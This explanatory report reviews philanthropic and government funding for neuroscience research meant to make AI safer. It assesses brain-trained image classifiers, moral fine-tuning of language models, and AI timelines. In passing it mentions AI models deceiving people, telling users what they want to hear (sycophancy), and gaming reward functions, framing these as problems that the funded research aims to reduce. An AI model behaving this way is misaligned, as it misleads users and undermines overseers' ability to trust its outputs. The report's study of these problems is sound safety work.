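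Foresight has also funded cheaper "lo-fi" emulation, in which researchers train a model on an organism's behavior, and often its neural activity, until the model predicts what the organism will do. They don't try to copy every cell. One grantee is developing a Turing test for these emulations. A mouse emulation would presumably pass if observers couldn't tell its behavior from a real mouse's. But an emulation could pass in familiar situations and still act differently in a new one. Critics have the same worry about partial brain emulations.

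A second group of grants aims to change AI systems directly. One project tests self-other overlap, which trains a model to have similar internal activity when it reasons about itself and about others. The researchers think this could make AI less deceptive, perhaps because a deceiver has to keep its own view separate from its victim's. They can test the idea on existing language models, without the long wait for a brain map. It is also close to what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025.

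Finally, Foresight wants to help people keep up with AI. It funded a review of whether brain-computer interfaces could let people supervise AI in real time within about five years. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* also proposed interfaces that would adjust an AI's behavior in response to a person's brain activity. Such an interface might improve supervision, but it wouldn't change the AI's goals.

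Like Amaranth, Foresight treats the brain as a model for safe AI, reasoning that the brain stays aligned with human values. But a person's brain is aligned with that person's own values, which other people may have good reason to fear.

The budget is also small for such an ambitious goal. Foresight wants concrete results within one to three years, but even the roadmap's optimistic projection for mapping a human brain is close to ten years and $1 billion. A $300,000 grant can pay for part of a method, or for a pilot study that attracts a bigger donor. These grants make more sense as seed money than as an attempt to build an emulation.

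Foresight Institute lists Andrew Payne among the past grantees of its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, and its past neurotechnology projects include a protocol for mapping whole brains with light microscopes. If that was Payne's grant, as seems likely, E11 has had a little direct funding for AI safety from someone other than Fickel.

### Moving from safety to science

Foresight Institute announced in 2025 that it was shifting the focus of its neurotechnology program and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third quarter. In its call for October 2026, it groups whole brain emulation with nanotechnology and longevity, which it describes as work that a good transition to AI would make possible. This almost reverses the original argument that emulation would help the transition go well.

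Foresight Institute's *AI-first science* still calls emulation a promising alternative to misaligned AI, and Foresight still scores applications partly on whether they reduce existential risk. But the examples are now about preserving brains, mapping them and predicting behavior. They no longer include fine-tuning AI on brain data, which had its own heading in 2025. Foresight may have lost some confidence in the safety case, or it may have new donors or a new interest in what AI can do for science.

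### The reasons funders give

Short timelines are the clearest reason funders give, but they draw different conclusions from them. Open Philanthropy introduced its 2025 call by saying that transformative AI was on the horizon, then asked mostly for research on current models. Foresight cites the same prospect as its reason for backing risky, unusual projects. Both views are reasonable. Studying today's language models now makes sense if dangerous AI will be a larger version of them, while a strange idea with a small chance of working soon becomes more attractive if the usual methods won't be ready in time. But the second argument is a much stronger reason to fund something like self-other overlap than a ten-year mapping program.

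Open Philanthropy also prefers questions that researchers can answer by experimenting on language models. It says this is usually more sensible than math or theory, and that even a theory has to apply to real neural networks. Neuroscientists experiment on brains, so they would still have to show that their findings held for a language model.

Funders may also lack the expertise to judge neuroscience proposals. Open Philanthropy says it sets a high bar for new architectures and moonshots partly because it may be unable to tell useful proposals from "off-target" ones. That statement was about AI research, and brain research would be even harder for its AI staff to judge. Such caution is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the research is bad.

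None of these funders seems to have said publicly that brain findings won't transfer to AI. Schmidt Sciences comes closest when it notes that frontier AI systems are distinctive, but it does so while recommending ideas from other fields. The roadmap's toy experiment gives a better reason to doubt that brain findings will transfer.

### Does a neglected field offer more per dollar?

Supporters can reply that the shortage of money is a reason to give, because a small field's best projects may still be unfunded, while an extra dollar in a crowded field goes to something less promising. Foresight chose its areas partly for this reason. Similarly, UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately focused on areas that AI safety researchers underrate.

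A common rule of thumb makes the argument easier to test. It assumes that each doubling of a field's money adds the same amount of value:

value = k · log(S)

Here S is the money the field receives each year and k measures how promising the field is. The value of one more dollar is then k/S. If two fields are equally promising and one has a tenth of the money, an extra dollar is ten times as valuable in that field.

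Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. If Foresight gave neurotechnology a quarter of its 2025 budget, that would be about $1.25 million. If these were the only two sources of funding, an extra dollar would do more good in neuroscience as long as neuroscience was more than about a tenth as promising as technical alignment and oversight. Counting the other alignment funders would make neuroscience look even more neglected.

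Astera has committed at least $100 million a year on average to brain-like AI, with safety as a stated aim. Counting that money reverses the result, giving neuroscience more than eight times as much funding as alignment. But most of it will probably go toward understanding and building intelligence. Research on where good goals come from and fair tests of fine-tuning on brain data are still underfunded, so the argument from neglect is much stronger for them than for neuroscience as a whole.

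The formula also assumes that the first dollars do the most good. That is plausible for a theorist's salary or an experiment on existing data, but a brain map may be of little use to AI safety until it covers the deep regions scientists want to study. Such a project needs a donor who can cover most of the cost, because many small grants could leave it unfinished.

The best evidence that good projects lacked money comes from an early appeal by Foresight Institute on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. Foresight had given $440,000 to ten projects that it thought could have used $2.4 million. It had also turned away 12 applications worth supporting, which requested between $890,000 and $3.1 million. The total gap was about $2.9 million to $5.1 million. But these figures include security and multi-agent research as well as neurotechnology, and Foresight gave them while asking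 for donations. Its budget later grew to about $5 million a year, so it may have closed much of the gap for a while.

In the same appeal, Foresight acknowledged that its chosen areas might not matter for AI safety, in which case even successful projects would achieve little. In the formula, k would be close to zero, and an area's neglect could not make up for that. Foresight also invited research into why each area might fail to make a difference.

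A funder who doubts the whole idea could start with a cheap test. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of an open language model on existing brain recordings of people making moral judgments, and a second copy on the same people's answers alone. They could then give both models moral questions unlike any in the training data. If the first model's answers matched people's more often, the recordings would have added information that the answers lacked. The attempt cited in the roadmap may have had too little data, so a larger test could still change a funder's mind in either direction.

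## Has the funded work made any AI system safer, and can it do so in time?

None of the projects described so far appears to have improved the safety of any AI system that people use. In laboratory tests, researchers have used brain recordings to make small image classifiers somewhat harder to fool. Most of the money has gone to earlier stages of the work.

A result can come at any of four levels:

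1. A tool or dataset, such as a microscopy method or a set of recordings.
2. A model of the brain that predicts what neurons do.
3. A method that someone has tested on an AI system.
4. A method that an AI developer uses.

| Funder | Furthest result so far |
|---|---|
| ARIA | Tools still in development |
| Astera | Theory, mainly Byrnes's hypotheses about social drives |
| Convergent Research | A tool: PRISM, E11's barcoding method, in a pilot |
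| BRAIN Initiative | Brain models: digital twins from MICrONS |
| Amaranth | Brain models: Enigma's models of mouse vision |
| Foresight | A method for language models, self-other overlap, which uses no brain data |
| IARPA | A tested method: image classifiers trained to match mouse recordings |

Among the areas neuroscience has influenced, interpretability has come closest to producing a safety method that developers use. Mineault and colleagues describe how people studying image classifiers borrowed the tuning curve, a plot of how strongly a neuron responds as a stimulus changes, and used it to identify a family of artificial units that detect curves at different angles. Researchers later learned to split a language model's activity into readable features and turn single features up or down. In one demonstration, this made the language model Claude keep bringing conversations back to the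 Golden Gate Bridge. Developers might use the same technique to suppress dishonest or dangerous answers. Neuroscience deserves some credit for this work, but the ideas came from decades of published research, not from the new brain recordings and maps.

### Image classifiers trained on animal brains

An early test came from a group that included Andreas Tolias, who now leads Enigma. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 grayscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. Single responses are very noisy, so the team trained a model to predict them and worked with its cleaner predictions. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the mouse's brain activity was. They then trained a classifier to minimize a penalty with two parts:

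L = L_task + α · L_similarity

The first part penalizes wrong labels. The second penalizes the network when its representations of two photographs are more or less alike than the mouse's brain responses to them, and α sets the weight of this penalty.

On the noisiest images, the classifier trained this way got about 50 percent right, while an ordinary one got about 20 percent. The team didn't see the same improvement when they used the raw recordings instead of the model's predictions. That supports one step in Amaranth's reasoning, because it means a good digital twin can be more useful than the data used to build it.

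The results on adversarial images were much weaker. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would fool each classifier, measured by the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Training | Median change needed to fool the classifier |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| Matched to another vision network | 0.0028 |
| Matched to random similarities | 0.0030 |
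| Matched to the mouse brain | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The mouse data raised the threshold by 0.0009, but random similarities raised it by 0.0005, so more than half of the gain may have had nothing to do with the mouse data. Adversarial training raised it about 29 times as much as the mouse data did. However, adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects poorly against kinds of attack that engineers didn't train for, whereas the mouse data helped a little against more than one kind.

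IARPA paid for the study, with further support from German public funders, a German foundation and Amazon. Like IARPA's money for MICrONS, this was enabling funding, even though the study was one of the few to test a safety property.

Li and colleagues didn't know which features of the mouse's brain activity helped, but they hoped to find out so that engineers could use the principle without recording from any animals. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) proposes comparing the photographs pixel by pixel instead. The pixel similarities have a correlation of 0.83 with those from the mouse model, so the two share about 69 percent of their variation. If the pixel method works as well as the mouse data, the mouse experiment was useful mainly because it led to that method.

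Experiments with monkeys gave larger gains, though against weak attacks. In 2022 Joel Dapello and colleagues trained a network to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps macaques recognize objects. According to the roadmap, they used 188 neurons and 2,880 images, and the network's accuracy under attack rose by about 21 percentage points. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.001, far less than the 0.029 that adversarial training withstood in the mouse study, although the two studies used different images. On a set of images unlike the training set, the gain was about 11 points. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) also found that training a network to predict the activity of monkey neurons as well as classify images made it more robust, with a gain of 9 points according to the roadmap.

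*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested whether making a network robust also makes it more like a monkey's visual cortex. Adversarial training had made the nine networks in the study less like ordinary networks but no more like the monkey's visual cortex. Engineers can therefore make a network more robust without making it more brain-like, though training on brain data could still be another way to improve robustness.

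*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) summarizes a broader 2025 comparison of 118 vision models by Hoak and colleagues. Models that matched people more closely tended to resist attacks better, but the relationship depended on how the researchers measured the match.

Data on where people click in a picture costs far less to collect than recordings from a monkey's brain, and it may provide some of the same help. Mineault and colleagues describe a 2023 study that trained vision models on data from people who had clicked on the important parts of pictures. The models became better at resisting one class of attack, and their activity came to resemble that of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex.

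The best argument for continuing is that adversarial training hasn't solved the problem either. According to the roadmap, the most robust classifiers for two standard sets of small images took as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and people still do better. Each further percentage point of robustness requires roughly twice the computing power. Brain-style matching added one point in the roadmap's toy simulation, which would be worth having if it held up at scale. To find out, researchers would have to add brain data to the strongest existing defense, but most studies the roadmap reviews compared their networks only with undefended ones.

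### Language models

Only one published experiment appears to have used brain data to train language models on a task close to AI safety. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used brain scans of people who had read short scenarios and rated how wrong each action was. They trained four language models on the scans, on questions about everyday morality, or on both. The largest model had 864 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

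This is the null result that the roadmap mentions. One model, RoBERTa-large, averaged 79.0 percent on the moral questions after training on questions alone and 80.6 percent when the team added the scans. The difference means little, because results for the same model trained the same way ranged from about 50 to more than 91 percent.

The training also didn't make the models more brain-like. Karpov and colleagues measured the correlation between the scans and predictions based on each model's internal activity. For RoBERTa-large, it fell from 0.173 to 0.156 after training on both kinds of data, and for the largest model it rose only from 0.271 to 0.273. The models predicted activity in brain areas for moral reasoning no better than in areas for vision, which were included as a control. The experiment didn't produce a language model with more brain-like moral processing, so it couldn't test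 whether such a model makes better judgments. It shows only that this method and this amount of data weren't enough to produce one.

Funders worried about AI risk paid for this work. AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers try safety research, supported the project. Karpov had a grant from Open Philanthropy's early-career program, paid by Good Ventures, and the Center on Long-Term Risk funded the supervisor, Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea. Open Philanthropy was presumably backing Karpov's career, so its grant doesn't show that it chose to fund neuroscience. But with these small grants, the project tested the fine-tuning idea more directly than any published result from Amaranth's much larger grant to Enigma.

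More recent experiments have worked better, but they measure how well a model handles language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. They trained each model to keep predicting words while removing whatever in its internal activity helped to predict brain scans. The scans were of eight people reading a chapter of Harry Potter and six people reading stories from a radio show. As a control, they trained other copies the same way but shuffled the order of the scans.

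They then compared the models on more than 200 language tasks. The models that had lost their match to the brain generally did worse, especially on grammar and meaning. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of scans and was inconsistent with the other. When Merlin and Toneva trained models to match the brain more closely, the models improved on language tasks.

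Their paper opens by noting that researchers expect brain-aligned models to be safer, citing the roadmap, but it doesn't test that expectation. The result isn't very surprising, since scans of people reading contain information about what the words mean. Removing everything in a model that predicts those scans would probably remove some of its information about meaning too.

*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports a similar benefit. Speech models that learned to predict several listeners' brain responses got better at tasks involving meaning. This is encouraging because it suggests that brain data can improve a modern AI model. But the roadmap's aim was safety, and so far the clearest gains in language have been in capability.

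*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* is the study most closely connected to a current safety problem. It concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, such as agreeing that a picture of a dog shows a cat. The paper claims that models that handle both pictures and text resist pressure from users better when they are more closely aligned with the early visual cortex. This is more useful in an AI assistant than resistance to random noise. A developer would still want to know whether brain alignment works better than training the model on conversations in which it politely disagrees, which would require no brain data.

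### Models of the mouse visual cortex

The foundation model of mouse visual cortex published in 2025 is probably the best scientific result connected with this funding. It came out of MICrONS, which IARPA and the BRAIN Initiative partly funded. Researchers trained a shared "core" on recordings of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice as they watched films. A model built on this core needed 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to predict its neurons' activity as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone. Mineault and colleagues describe what appears to be an earlier version of the foundation model.

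The result means that mice process what they see similarly enough that scientists can learn the general pattern once and reuse it. Scientists can also test thousands of images on the model and show live animals only the most interesting ones.

The Enigma Project is extending this approach with Amaranth's money. Stanford says the project's models have about one billion parameters, roughly as many as the Llama model in Merlin and Toneva's study. Stanford's description covers the models' purpose and possible uses but gives no measure of how well they work. Neither the project's size nor its aims show that it has made an AI system safer.

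More data should help, but slowly. Mineault and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study of mouse vision and found that additional data improved the model's shared core much more slowly than the part fitted to each neuron. They recommend pooling recordings from many animals, as Enigma does.

For AI safety, the important question is whether such a model inherits the robustness of animal vision. According to the roadmap, as revised in April 2025, nobody was known to have trained a network purely to imitate neurons on a large scale and then tested it with adversarial images. Enigma seems well placed to do this, since it already has the models and the recordings. If a model of mouse vision were as easy to fool as an ordinary network, it would lack the property that Amaranth's argument depends on, however well it predicted neurons' responses to normal films.

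Even a good result would be several steps from a safer AI agent, since we probably can't learn much about honesty or cooperation from the visual cortex.

### When could the research finish?

The research programs run on schedules of three to ten years, and forecasts for powerful AI differ by more than 20 years.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026), estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate it would double eight or nine times in three years. If AI systems could do one day's work in April 2026, by April 2029 they could do tasks that take a person 256 to 512 working days, or about one to two working years. The trend may not last that long, and a system that can do long tasks isn't necessarily an AGI, but 2029 is a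 reasonable date for planning around fast progress.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, predicts a late arrival for AGI. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could become dangerous well before it met that standard.

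| Work | Expected finish | Done by spring 2029? |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments on existing brain recordings | A year or two after they start | Yes |
| E11's development of PRISM | 2028 or 2029, if it keeps to a normal FRO term | Probably |
| E11's plan for a mouse connectome | December 2029 | No |
| ARIA's second brain program | About 2031 | No |
| The roadmap's five coordinated projects | Late 2031 to early 2032 | No |
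| BRAIN CONNECTS | 2032 at the earliest | Better methods, but no complete set of maps |
| Payne and Marblestone's five brain maps | Five years after Congress pays for them | No |
| Astera's programs | Around 2035 | Early findings only |

Under the slow forecast, everything in the table could finish with more than ten years to spare. Under the fast one, only the experiments on existing data and some of the tools would be ready in time.

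The dates, including the roadmap's seven years, also cover only the research. Turning recordings or maps into a method that a company adopts would take longer. Li and colleagues tested their mouse-trained classifier in 2019. Seven years later, no AI developer is known to use the method, and the comparisons it needed with strong defenses are still scarce.

Recording technology is also improving more slowly than AI. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, in three years scientists could record nearly four times as many neurons with imaging and about one and a half times as many with electrodes, but AI would have 12 to 64 times as much computing power. They think enough money could cut the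 doubling time for electrodes to two years, which is still more than twice the doubling time for computing power.

### Could it still help in time?

One reply is that AI will speed up neuroscience, as it already has. In the Allen Institute's podcast about MICrONS, Tolias says that the team used machine learning at almost every step between the microscope images and the finished map. AI could help even more with proofreading, the most expensive step.

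How much time this saves depends on the share of the work that happens in a laboratory. If a project needs W years with animals and microscopes, and A years of analysis that AI can do s times faster, the total is

T = W + A/s

A five-year project with three years of laboratory work and two of analysis would take 3.2 years if the analysis went ten times faster. Even with instant analysis it would take three years, because mice have to grow up and microscopes have to scan the tissue. More microscopes would shorten the scanning but require more money. AI that can do most of a neuroscientist's thinking may also be the kind of AI the research was meant to make safe. The reply therefore works best if AI becomes useful in the laboratory several years before it becomes dangerous outside it.

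Another reply is that some brain data could be useful almost immediately. Mineault and colleagues count about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in open archives. One project scanned people while they watched roughly 50 hours of the television series Friends. These scans might help a model learn how people follow a conversation or guess what someone else is thinking, though the project wasn't designed to study moral judgment.

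Companies could also collect brain signals while people rate an AI model's answers. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests adding EEG, which measures electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to AI developers' existing rating sessions, and argues that the extra cost would be small. Developers could train the reward function to predict the raters' brain signals as well as their scores, which might make that function harder for a model to game.

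Two recent experiments took early steps toward using brain signals to guide AI systems. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) found that EEG can predict whether a user is satisfied, and used the prediction to guide an image generator while it was running. The work is mainly meant to help people who have trouble speaking or moving. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) tried to estimate how well an AI agent was performing from a person's brain activity, measured by shining light through the scalp. The paper describes this as a first step toward training agents on such signals.

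Both methods are fast enough to matter even on the fast forecast, but their signals carry little information. The roadmap's survey of brain-computer interfaces lists 1.3 bits per second for spelling words with ordinary EEG and 0.08 for the light-based method, compared with at most about 10 for many kinds of behavior and an average of 39 for speech. A rater may tell the developer more by pressing a button. Satisfaction is also a doubtful target for safety, because flattery often satisfies people. A signal that showed when a rater felt misled would be more useful, if one exists.

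These experiments don't need a large program. Li and colleagues trained each classifier in about four and a half hours on one graphics card, and Karpov and colleagues needed 292 hours of computing for all their runs. Larger language models would cost more, but still far less than a brain map. Lack of time therefore can't explain why so few people have compared brain data with ordinary safety training. More likely, the neuroscientists have mostly been trying to understand brains, while AI safety researchers had cheaper methods to try first.

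The last reply is that AI may progress slowly enough for the long projects to be useful. A donor doesn't have to expect slow progress to fund them. If she gives it a 40 percent chance and thinks a mouse connectome would be useless if progress is fast, the connectome is worth 40 percent of what it would be worth if she were certain of having enough time. Funding it could still be a good use of money if few others are paying for it and the later steps are likely to work.

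But a slow forecast also gives her a reason to wait. If imaging keeps improving at its present rate, in five years scientists will be able to record nearly nine times as many neurons at once, so the same grant would buy much more data. This argument is weaker for work that improves the tools themselves, such as E11's barcodes or new electrodes, because costs won't fall unless someone funds that work now. On a slow forecast, she should therefore fund the tools and the cheap experiments first, and the most expensive maps after the tools improve.
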